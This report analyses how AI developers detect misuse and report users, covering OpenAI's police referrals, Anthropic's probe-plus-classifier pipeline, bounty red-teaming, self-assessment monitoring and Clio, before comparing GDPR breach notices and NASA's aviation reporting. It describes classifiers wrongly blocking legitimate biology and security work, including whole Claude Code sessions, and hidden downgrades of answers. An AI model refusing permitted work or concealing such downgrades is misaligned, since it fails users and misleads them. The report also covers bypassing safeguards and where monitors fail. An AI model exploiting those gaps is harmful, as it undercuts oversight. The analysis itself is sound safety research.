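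The figure of over 200 referrals can't show whether the looser criteria work. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. The total could be ten times the number before the shooting or about the same, and it could include 150 dangerous users or five. OpenAI also gave no estimate of how many dangerous users it missed.

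OpenAI's other statistics count requests that governments made to the company, not referrals that it made to police. Emergency requests rose from 10 in the second half of 2025 to 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The report for the second half of 2025 shows that OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the 10 requests. Judging by these small numbers, OpenAI's own referrals now seem to be the main way that police learn of urgent threats on ChatGPT, though the company publishes less about them than about government requests.

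### The farmer in Espírito Santo

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news stories. One was about cyberstalking in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, whom police accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. He now wears a court-ordered tracking bracelet and may not approach his son.

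If the accusation is true, OpenAI may have saved a child's life. But the farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

ChatGPT's replies could greatly change how a user's messages read. Suppose a user types "at night, while he's asleep". This is chilling on its own, but the user may be answering a chatbot that has just asked how the villain in a story gets into the house. The replies could also count against the user, for example if ChatGPT kept urging him to get help and he kept returning to the plan. Investigators who see only the user's messages can't tell these cases apart.

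So far only the lawyer has made this claim, and OpenAI may have had a reason to send only the user's side, such as a wish to disclose as little as possible. But the company has a conflict of interest, because plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged violent users, and its replies may therefore be evidence against OpenAI as well as about the user. Requiring companies to send both sides of the relevant exchange would remove the temptation to leave out the replies and would reduce users' privacy only slightly more.

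The case is also weak evidence about the third quarter. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he was detained around 20 June, and OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter began.

### What OpenAI's safety report would need to contain

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing particular statistics. Readers would learn little from examples alone, because a company can nearly always find a few referrals that went well.

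To show what the new criteria changed, OpenAI would have to publish the number of referrals each quarter since at least early 2025, with the date of each change to the criteria. It would also need to publish how many cases investigators examined in depth and how many recommended referrals the company decided against. A breakdown by country would show whether a few police forces receive most of the referrals.

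Outcomes are harder to report because OpenAI can't know what happened unless the police tell it, and banks' experience suggests that they often won't. Even with full information, an attack that the police prevented can look like a false alarm, since in both cases they visit someone and nothing happens afterwards. OpenAI could partly address this by counting how often officers found evidence outside the chat, such as a weapon the user was not allowed to own or a written plan. It could also report how many cases the police closed without action and how many users turned out to be writing fiction.

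An estimate of false negatives would be the hardest number to produce. After each serious attack it learns of, OpenAI could check, as it had to for Tumbler Ridge, whether the attacker had an account, whether its systems had flagged the account and what reviewers decided. If it published the results for every such attack, outsiders could see whether most failures came from the classifier, the reviewers or the search for returning users.

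Anthropic also refers users to the police, but developers publish too little for anyone to compare them. Bill C-34 would make comparison easier. According to the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the large chatbot services covered by the bill would have to publish their plans for escalating serious risks to the police, with data on how often they do so. But as with CyberTipline reports, a high number would not show that a company was diligent.

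## Misuse classifiers and staged review at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI refers so few users to the police that it must do nearly all the sorting of cases internally. Anthropic sorts its traffic in a similar way and has published detailed tests of the software it uses.

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor for misuse in stages. They first run all traffic through a check that uses very little compute. A stronger model, which needs more compute, examines whatever the check flags. People then review the accounts that still look dangerous. Anthropic uses versions of its own model, Claude, as classifiers.

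In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system at Anthropic in which a first check sent about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger model, which refused about 0.05% of all traffic. Out of a million exchanges, the stronger model would examine 55,000 and block 500. The first check can raise many false alarms because each one uses only a little computing time.

OpenAI's monitor for biological misuse also has two tiers. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first as "a fast, topical classifier model" that checks whether content is related to biology. Only biology content goes to the second tier, which uses more compute. A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, so the first tier should miss little. But it will also flag students revising for biology exams, so the second tier has to distinguish them from people who intend harm.

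The first check in Cunningham and colleagues' system looks for attempts to get around the safeguards rather than for a particular topic. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach, at least for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, the first check escalates any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity.

### How the cheap check works

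While a language model writes, it computes a long list of internal numbers, its activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). Anthropic's first check is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

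A single odd word could set off such a probe, so the researchers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens. A harmless conversation and a dangerous one may also open with the same paragraph. Because the training data labels only whole conversations, ordinary training would teach the probe to give that paragraph an intermediate score. The researchers instead gave most weight to the places where the probe's scores for harm were highest, so it can score a harmless opening low and raise the score if the conversation turns dangerous.

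If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

This design partly avoids the main weakness of a second check, which is that it may repeat the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attempted attacks agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, so the probe evidently detects something missed by models that read the text.

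However, the comparison used attacks, so it provides little evidence about whether the two checks make independent mistakes on harmless messages. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. Scientists may therefore account for a good share of the false alarms that reach the second stage.

### Attacks, refusals and computing costs

The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to read the user's message and another to read the model's answer. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that set out which content to allow or forbid, then used it to generate artificial training examples. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to use widely.

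Anthropic tested the successor by offering bounties to people who could defeat it. Participants looked for a single method that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a checklist. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as complete as those of a model without safeguards.

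| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

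An answer can look harmless without the message that prompted it, and classifying the two together roughly halved the rate at which testers found vulnerabilities.

The final system had the lowest rate, but the numbers are small. At the first system's rate, testers would have found three to four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and bounties between some of the tests. Experts working outside the bounty programme found methods that worked across all the questions against the third system, using a lot of effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore show that the safeguards are hard to defeat, but probably understate what a well-funded group could do.

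The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. The clearest improvement is that the new design adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model, which is little enough to check all traffic. The older design added about 23%, if that earlier figure still applied.

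The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025 and includes both correct and mistaken refusals. If one exchange in a million were a real attempt to get help with such a weapon, at most one refusal in 500 would be correct. In a reporting system, that many false alarms would flood the detectives who had to read them. Here no detective has to read the refused exchanges, and harmless users lose only an answer.

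### Refusing instead of reporting

A bank that refuses a suspicious payment may still have to report it without telling the customer. An AI developer can often prevent the harm by refusing to answer, even if it never learns who was asking, and it can tell the user about the refusal straight away. As with Amazon's deletions and reports, a developer can reasonably set a much lower threshold for refusing than for reporting, because a wrongful refusal usually does much less damage than a wrongful report.

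Anthropic set its misuse classifiers to a very sensitive threshold when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier fires, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In biology, they blocked almost everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked a band of questions that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while Anthropic improved the classifiers.

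This seems a reasonable choice if a mistake in the other direction could help someone build a biological weapon. The choice was easier for Anthropic because it had a weaker model to fall back on. A patient who asks about a blood test still gets a decent answer from that model, whereas a bank has no similar fallback for a customer it distrusts.

At first, though, Anthropic didn't always tell users what had happened. In June, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company would start disclosing when it rejected or downgraded a request. The blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's apology in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company had chosen hidden safeguards because people can probe visible ones, which therefore have to be broader and catch more harmless requests. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that visible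 safeguards would mean more false positives for a while.

The argument for secrecy is stronger here than it was for the structuring seizures, since the hidden system apparently did affect fewer honest people. But a scientist who unknowingly gets a worse answer may rely on it, and can't complain about a mistake nobody has disclosed. When each mistake results in a weaker answer, it's probably better to make more mistakes that users can see than fewer that they can't.

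The guarded model also refuses some requests itself. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Both kinds of error can fall together if the model gets better at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones, whereas changing a threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

However, a missed case could now do much more damage than two years ago, when it would have given a criminal some mediocre code. OpenAI concluded that Astra reaches the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity after the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Developers therefore have a reason to accept more wrongful refusals.

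### Complaints from biologists and security engineers

Fable 5 was supposed to be especially useful for drug discovery, but its safeguards sent many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers.

Software engineers had similar complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) collected user reports of blocks on routine work, such as installing software on devices, auditing a server and making one's own program more secure. Some users said that after one block, the tool rejected every later message in the session. An independent web page that collects complaints can't show how common the problem was. If the reports are right, an engineer could lose a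 whole session's work to a single false alarm.

Legitimate research in these fields often looks exactly like misuse. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the microbe the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A classifier that processes only the conversation may be unable to tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one, however accurate it becomes.

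The classifier can at least be made to interrupt patients and students less often. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. If the safeguards caught almost all biology questions at launch, and people still ask the same mix of questions, roughly one in seven would still go to the weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there, so the update does little for professional biologists.

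Security engineers got a similar improvement in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports it both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, which are different measures because some interventions are correct. Part of the fall also came from a rule change. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still blocks it from looking for them in compiled programs, a method attackers use more because they often lack the source code. The rule change may well be sensible, but it reduces interruptions without making the classifier any better at recognising harm, so 60% is a poor measure of how much the classifier improved.

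Anthropic also tested the classifiers on sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive, such as those spent fixing known flaws. The classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, but more than with the less capable Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

### Verified access for experts

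Both companies mainly respond to the experts by checking who they are and then relaxing the safeguards for them. Verification can help where a better classifier can't, because it gives the developer information that isn't in the conversation.

Anthropic runs one programme for security work and another for the life sciences. The security programme gives approved users some Claude models with fewer cyber restrictions. The life sciences programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government, offers Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, but its safeguards allow professional research. In September the programme had just enrolled its first participants, and only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

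OpenAI has offered similar arrangements for longer. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers less restricted access to certain institutions that already have contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before approving them. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and how they want to use OpenAI's mainline models. In April 2026, OpenAI limited access to a separate life sciences model to selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). They had to have strong security and be doing legitimate research to improve human health.

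These programmes suit a large drug company much better than a doctoral student, a retired virologist or a small laboratory in Kenya. A security researcher who works alone may do good work but have no employer to vouch for it. The developer has little reason to spend three hours checking one person who pays $20 a month. For much the same reason, banks seldom exempt grocery shops from cash reports.

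Verification can also give access to someone dangerous. A respected institute may employ one person who means harm, or an outsider may get one of its passwords. Developers should therefore keep monitoring verified users. They could set the classifier to block less for these users and still have a person review unusual activity, which would be manageable because there are far fewer verified accounts than ordinary ones.

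### Reviewing accounts without reading everything

A developer can't tell from a refusal whether the user is a novelist or a terrorist. Someone has to look at what else the account has done, and there are far too many accounts for people to review them all.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used Claude to help choose which conversations human reviewers see. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each response, Claude receives a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. It states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, then explains its assessment in a sentence. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

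On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high-priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can also be wrong, and they exclude harmful conversations that both models missed. Claude may also misjudge a conversation in which somebody has already misled it.

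Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce far too many alerts for people to read, so reviewers need the priority score to start with the worst cases. The note on whether Claude refused also helps them distinguish users who got dangerous help from those who only asked for it.

Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model condenses many interactions into summaries and flags those that suggest harm. The model has instructions to look for listed harms and to flag any other obvious misuse. A reviewer can then read a page about an account instead of 400 conversations. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original conversations, which makes sense because the summaries can also contain private information.

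Anthropic's Clio system groups millions of conversations by subject to show patterns across many users, so that nobody has to read them all (*Clio*, 2024). A model first writes a short description of each conversation without personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, drops very small groups and has another model check the remaining summaries for personal information. An analyst might notice a group of 3,000 conversations that all ask for nearly identical comments about the same politician, even if no classifier was designed to detect them.

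The privacy protection limits what Clio can find because it drops small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example cutoff. With that setting, Clio could reveal a propaganda network but probably not a lone teenager planning a shooting. High accuracy on ordinary topics also would not show that Clio is good at finding misuse, because dangerous conversations are so rare that it could group 95% of all conversations correctly and still misplace every dangerous one. *CLIOPATRA* also argues that private information can leak through the summaries despite the protection.

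Anthropic describes its investigators as a "safety net" for harms that its standard detection misses, and says they have used Clio and hierarchical summaries. The investigators can follow up an odd pattern and look for connected accounts, which no single alert would reveal.

Some business customers don't let Anthropic keep their conversations, which makes this kind of review difficult. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public testing in November 2026, are meant to solve this problem. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system can find misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer also does the human review.

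A hospital's security team may understand an odd request from one of its researchers much better than a reviewer at Anthropic would, and fewer outsiders read the hospital's data if its own team does the review. Having a customer investigate its own use should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, but badly if the customer's managers are responsible for the misuse.

### Bans and appeals

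Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans.

About 3% of appeals in the second half therefore succeeded, and Anthropic reversed about one ban in 850. This reversal rate doesn't measure how many bans were wrong, because not everyone appeals. A spammer with 500 fake accounts is unlikely to appeal against each ban, and an honest user may switch to another chatbot. Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries, whether or not they are dangerous. If most bans are of that kind, the overall reversal rate could be low even if Anthropic often banned novelists by mistake.

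Few of these bans can have led to police referrals. Banning an account takes much less work than referring a user and needs no outside cooperation. It also sends no report to the police, which is the main reason AI developers have not yet caused a flood of reports like the one in banking. But banning the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account without a police referral did not prevent the shooting.

### Known attacks and undiscovered misuse

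A developer can save the text of an attack and test each new classifier on it. In summer 2026, a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards led to US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when the model returned, its new classifier blocked that method "in over 99% of cases". Banks can also rerun old payments through new software, but they seldom find out which of those payments were laundering.

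Careful developers also test classifiers on attacks that were not used in training. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had kept out of the training data, and their best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. Anthropic reports that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 scored at the top of its test of harmful hacking requests. Anthropic also uses an automated attacker that can call the model up to 400 times to pursue a goal such as encrypting a victim's files.

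All of these tests measure how well the classifiers handle attacks that Anthropic has thought of or found. A classifier that blocks every one can still miss a new attack, and it can't catch anything in traffic it doesn't check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which a more accurate classifier would not have closed.

Missed cases usually stay hidden because a successful misuser has no reason to tell anyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved Fable or Mythos models, and that one was distillation. The strict safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 came out in June, so it was available for less than three months of the period, and the count leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch. The company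 also says it chose notable cases, not typical ones.

Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment, a new method, revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

Comparing the results of two detectors that work differently can give a rough estimate of how many harmful accounts both have missed. Suppose one finds 100 harmful accounts and another finds 80, with 40 on both lists. The second detector found 40% of the first one's accounts. If it also found 40% of all harmful accounts, its 80 imply a total of 200. The two lists contain 140 different accounts, so about 60 remain undiscovered. The real number would probably be higher, because some accounts are hard for any detector to spot.

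### Error rates that remain unpublished

Anthropic has published how much traffic its classifiers refuse and how they perform against test attacks. It does not seem to have published what share of its refusals on real traffic are correct, or how many harmful requests get through. It also publishes how many accounts it bans, but apparently not how many flagged accounts its human reviewers clear or how often they clear somebody dangerous. OpenAI also gave no error rate with its count of police referrals.

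Some of these numbers would be easy to produce. Reviewers could read 1,000 randomly chosen refusals and count the mistakes, though those users would lose some privacy. They could do the same for bans and publish the results separately for each kind of offence, so that mistaken bans of biologists weren't hidden among a million bans of fake accounts.

The share of harmful cases that get through is much harder to measure. If one unflagged conversation in a million is dangerous, reviewers would have to read about a million to find one. They would do better to read conversations that scored just below the threshold and conversations from accounts that a different detector had flagged. This would still miss people whose conversations look ordinary, but it would show whether a slightly lower threshold would flag more dangerous users or only more students.

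## Data-breach notices and aviation safety reports

AI developers have a reason not to publish how often their safeguards fail. Companies that lose customers' data and pilots who make mistakes have similar reasons to keep quiet, yet both report themselves in large numbers. Companies face fines under European law if they don't report a serious data breach, and American pilots who report a mistake can avoid the penalty for it.

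### Three days to report a breach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. An organisation that loses personal data, or lets the wrong person see it, must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It is exempt only if the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people (LexBlog, 2025). A hospital must report losing a readable list of patients, for example, but may not have to report losing a properly encrypted laptop. An organisation that fails to report can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

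This wording favours reporting in doubtful cases. A company can't claim that a risk is unlikely if it can't tell whether anyone is at risk, and many companies still can't tell three days after discovering an intrusion. The 72 hours include nights and weekends, so a company that finds an intruder on Friday evening has until Monday evening to report.

Suppose 100 companies each discover that someone broke into their network. After three weeks of investigation, 85 will establish that the intruder never reached any personal data, but on the third day none of them knows, so all 100 report. Lower fines would not prevent many of the 85 unnecessary reports, because the companies are following the law as written. A three-week deadline would prevent them, but the regulator would hear about the 15 real thefts nearly three weeks later.

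The United Kingdom, then still in the EU, saw unnecessary reports almost immediately. In the speech *CBI Cyber Security*, Dipple-Johnstone (2018), a deputy commissioner of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said its breach line had received around 500 calls a week since May. Roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to an officer, that their breach didn't meet the threshold for reporting.

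So a third of the calls were false alarms, but talking to an officer seems to have stopped most of them from becoming formal reports. The call works well as a second check because the caller knows what happened and the officer knows what the law requires. It also requires fairly few staff. If each call takes half an hour, seven people can handle 500 a week, and the false alarms occupy about two of those people.

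Dipple-Johnstone said some organisations over-reported to be transparent, some to manage their perceived risk, and some because they thought they had to report everything. Only the second reason is clearly defensive, and better guidance should fix the third. Lawyers put more weight on fear. A year after the law took effect, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons said many organisations were reporting as a precaution against a large fine, because regulators had given little detailed guidance and it was often very difficult to assess a breach so early.

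The ICO had not yet fined anyone under the new law when Dipple-Johnstone spoke, and he said the expectation of enormous fines from the first day was a myth. British companies apparently over-reported because of the fines the regulator could impose. But Dutch banks reported little until some of them had paid large settlements, perhaps because the old Dutch maximum fine was too small to frighten them.

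The short deadline also made reports less informative. Dipple-Johnstone complained about callers who said that a breach affected lots of customers but that their general counsel hadn't authorised them to say more.

He expected over-reporting to fade as organisations became familiar with the threshold. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth reported that the ICO received 13,840 breach reports in the year to March 2019, up from 3,311 the year before, and thought organisations had clearly over-reported. But the ICO described the increase as a sign that organisations were taking the law seriously. A company that heard both messages might reasonably conclude that an unnecessary report would do it no harm.

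Companies over-report even though they may incriminate themselves, partly because breaches are hard to hide. The thief may publish the data or use it to defraud customers. The ICO also promised to consider cooperation when deciding on penalties, and said it closed many thousands of incidents a year without a fine. But a company that finds a breach nobody else could discover has much less to fear from staying silent. The ICO could be receiving too many reports of trivial breaches and too few of embarrassing ones, and it could not detect the missing reports from its totals.

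### The proposal to report fewer breaches

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing these rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

| | Current rule | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When to tell the regulator | Unless a risk to people is unlikely | If a high risk to people is likely |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours |
| Form | Each regulator's own | A common EU template |
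| Where to send it | National regulator | A single EU entry point |

The extra day probably matters least. The law firm White & Case (2026) expects it to make very little difference for most companies, because first reports are vague and the details follow later. In the example, a fourth day would help hardly any of the 85 companies that need three weeks to find out what happened.

The new threshold would have a much larger effect because it reverses the rule for doubtful cases. A company that can't tell how serious a breach is must currently report it, but would not have to under the proposal. Most of the 85 needless reports would disappear, but the 15 companies with real thefts might also wait until they found evidence of high risk.

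Raising the threshold for reporting breaches to regulators could also leave some customers unwarned. The GDPR requires companies to tell the people affected when a breach is likely to put them at high risk. Companies currently report less serious breaches to the regulator too, so it can order a company that has underestimated the danger to warn its customers. If companies had to report only high-risk breaches to the regulator, one that made this mistake would tell nobody. Regulators could inspect a sample of the internal records that companies must keep of all their breaches, but they would find most mistakes too late to help the customers.

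Europe's data-protection authorities nonetheless supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion in February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The same opinion opposed the Commission's changes to the definition of personal data, so the authorities were not simply deferring to it. They receive the reports, and they evidently think they can do without many of them.

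The single entry point is more controversial. In June 2026, Agence Europe reported that several member states rejected it because it would be complex and might make information systems less secure. The member states agreed a negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). They still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament, where a dispute within the largest political group paused negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv. The 72-hour rule stays in force until the member states and Parliament agree.

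### How pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

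The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA recognised pilots would trust the programme less because the agency also punishes them. It therefore asked the space agency NASA, which can't punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976 with FAA funding. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can use it.

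NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how reports are handled. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to 11,000 feet instead of 10,000. The pilot writes an account of the mistake, with a name and phone number on a strip at the top of the form. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can often tell whether a mistake was ordinary carelessness or something another crew could easily repeat.

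If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing procedure, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it, but it cannot order a correction. One alert in 2023 concerned two official charts that showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and arranged to correct it.

Analysts then choose some reports for full study. They combine accounts of the same event, such as the pilot's and the controller's, and sometimes phone the pilot to clarify a point. They classify what went wrong, remove anything that could identify the people involved, and add the account to a public database. NASA sends the strip with the pilot's name back to the pilot and destroys the original report.

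The pilot keeps the strip because it can prevent a punishment. Under federal rules, the FAA may not use the report itself in an enforcement case, but it may learn about the altitude mistake from radar. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives any fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
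3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent the report within ten days.

The strip proves that the pilot met the deadline, so NASA never has to tell the FAA who reported. The five-year condition limits how far a careless pilot can rely on the scheme.

Because of this secrecy, the FAA can't use a report about a pilot who often takes foolish risks to find that pilot, and nobody can ask further questions once NASA has destroyed the original. The FAA accepts these limits because it probably wouldn't have received the report otherwise. Removing names works better in aviation than it might for AI incidents, since thousands of pilots fly the same routes while only a handful of companies run the largest AI models.

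### 126,000 reports a year

NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023, or about 8,800 a month. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the paperwork burden, puts the expected total for that year at about 126,000. Airlines forward 85% of these reports from their own reporting systems, which spares employees writing the same account twice and has probably raised the total. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system now generally receives over 10,000 reports a month.

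A small staff can screen all 126,000 aviation safety reports that NASA receives in a year. If two analysts each spend three minutes on every report, the work takes 12,600 hours, or about seven people working full time for a year. NASA spends roughly $3 million a year on processing, or about $24 per report. The Dutch financial intelligence unit could not screen its three million reports this way.

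Full analysis takes much longer, and only a minority of reports receive it. An undated InvestigateWest article put the share at 20% and quoted Linda Connell, then the system's director, as saying that funding had been flat since 1997. Flight Safety Foundation gives about 13% for 2008 to 2011, when NASA received some 219,000 reports, which means analysts fully studied roughly 7,000 a year. If they still study about that many, the share is now below 6%.

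A falling share could mean that analysts now miss useful lessons, or that more of the reports are routine. Analysts learn less from the tenth account of the same confusing taxiway than from the first. But the selection depends on their judgement, and a report that looked dull might have been the first sign of a new problem. NASA keeps a basic classification of every report, which helps with counting but would not preserve details the analysts overlooked.

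In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 aviation safety reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. It doesn't treat the other 245 as false alarms, because they may help researchers understand fatigue or explain why crews misread a chart. A bank might regard the same ratio as a sign of very low precision.

### What the reports can't show

Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the totals to work out how often something happens. The FAA warns that the reports should generally not be used to measure trends. If reports of near misses at an airport double, there may have been more near misses, or crews may have read about one and started to pay attention. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper describing an accident database, cites research by Gao and colleagues in which accidents helped to predict later voluntary reports in US commercial aviation. Reports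 may therefore rise because an accident frightened people, even if the danger hasn't changed. The paper also cites interviews in which pilots in Greece said fear of blame and career damage kept them from reporting incidents.

NASA also doesn't verify the reports it receives. A pilot who wants to look careful may leave out a conversation that distracted the crew, and the FAA notes that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence.

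Some pilots file mainly for the protection. The FAA says people may report to "minimize their culpability", but considers this increasingly the exception. It gives no figures, and the motive would be hard to measure because a pilot can want both to avoid a suspension and to warn others. A 2000 paper published by the Transportation Research Board calls the immunity a strong motivation, though not the only one.

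Pilots who file reports to protect themselves are reporting defensively, but this does much less damage than defensive reporting by banks, which may report a customer without any real suspicion to describe. The pilot has usually made an actual mistake, and an account of it can help other crews whatever the pilot's motive. The report is also mainly about the person who chose to send it, not an unsuspecting customer.

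Acting on a false or exaggerated report also does less harm. NASA looks for hazards rather than culprits, so a mistaken alert might lead an airport to inspect a sign that turns out to be clear. NASA can therefore reasonably forward a single unverified report when police would want more evidence.

### Deadlines, penalties and the capacity to read

A pilot usually knows what happened as soon as the aircraft lands, while a company that has found an intruder may need weeks to find out. The ten-day deadline for pilots' safety reports therefore produces fewer empty reports than the 72-hour deadline for breach notices would. A short deadline makes sense if the recipient can use partial information, for example to tell a hospital to warn its patients. Otherwise, it mostly brings in reports that the sender would soon have found unnecessary.

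People will send trivial reports whether they are penalised for silence or rewarded for reporting. A company will report a doubtful breach to avoid a possible €10 million fine, just as a pilot will report a doubtful violation to protect a licence. However, a company that stays silent risks a GDPR fine only if somebody later discovers the breach, whereas a pilot gains protection by reporting even a mistake nobody had noticed. Rewards are therefore probably better at revealing failures that only the reporter knows about. Offering the same waiver to a large company would be risky if the company preferred to keep reporting a dangerous practice it could fix, although the FAA's conditions reduce this problem by excluding deliberate violations and recent offenders.

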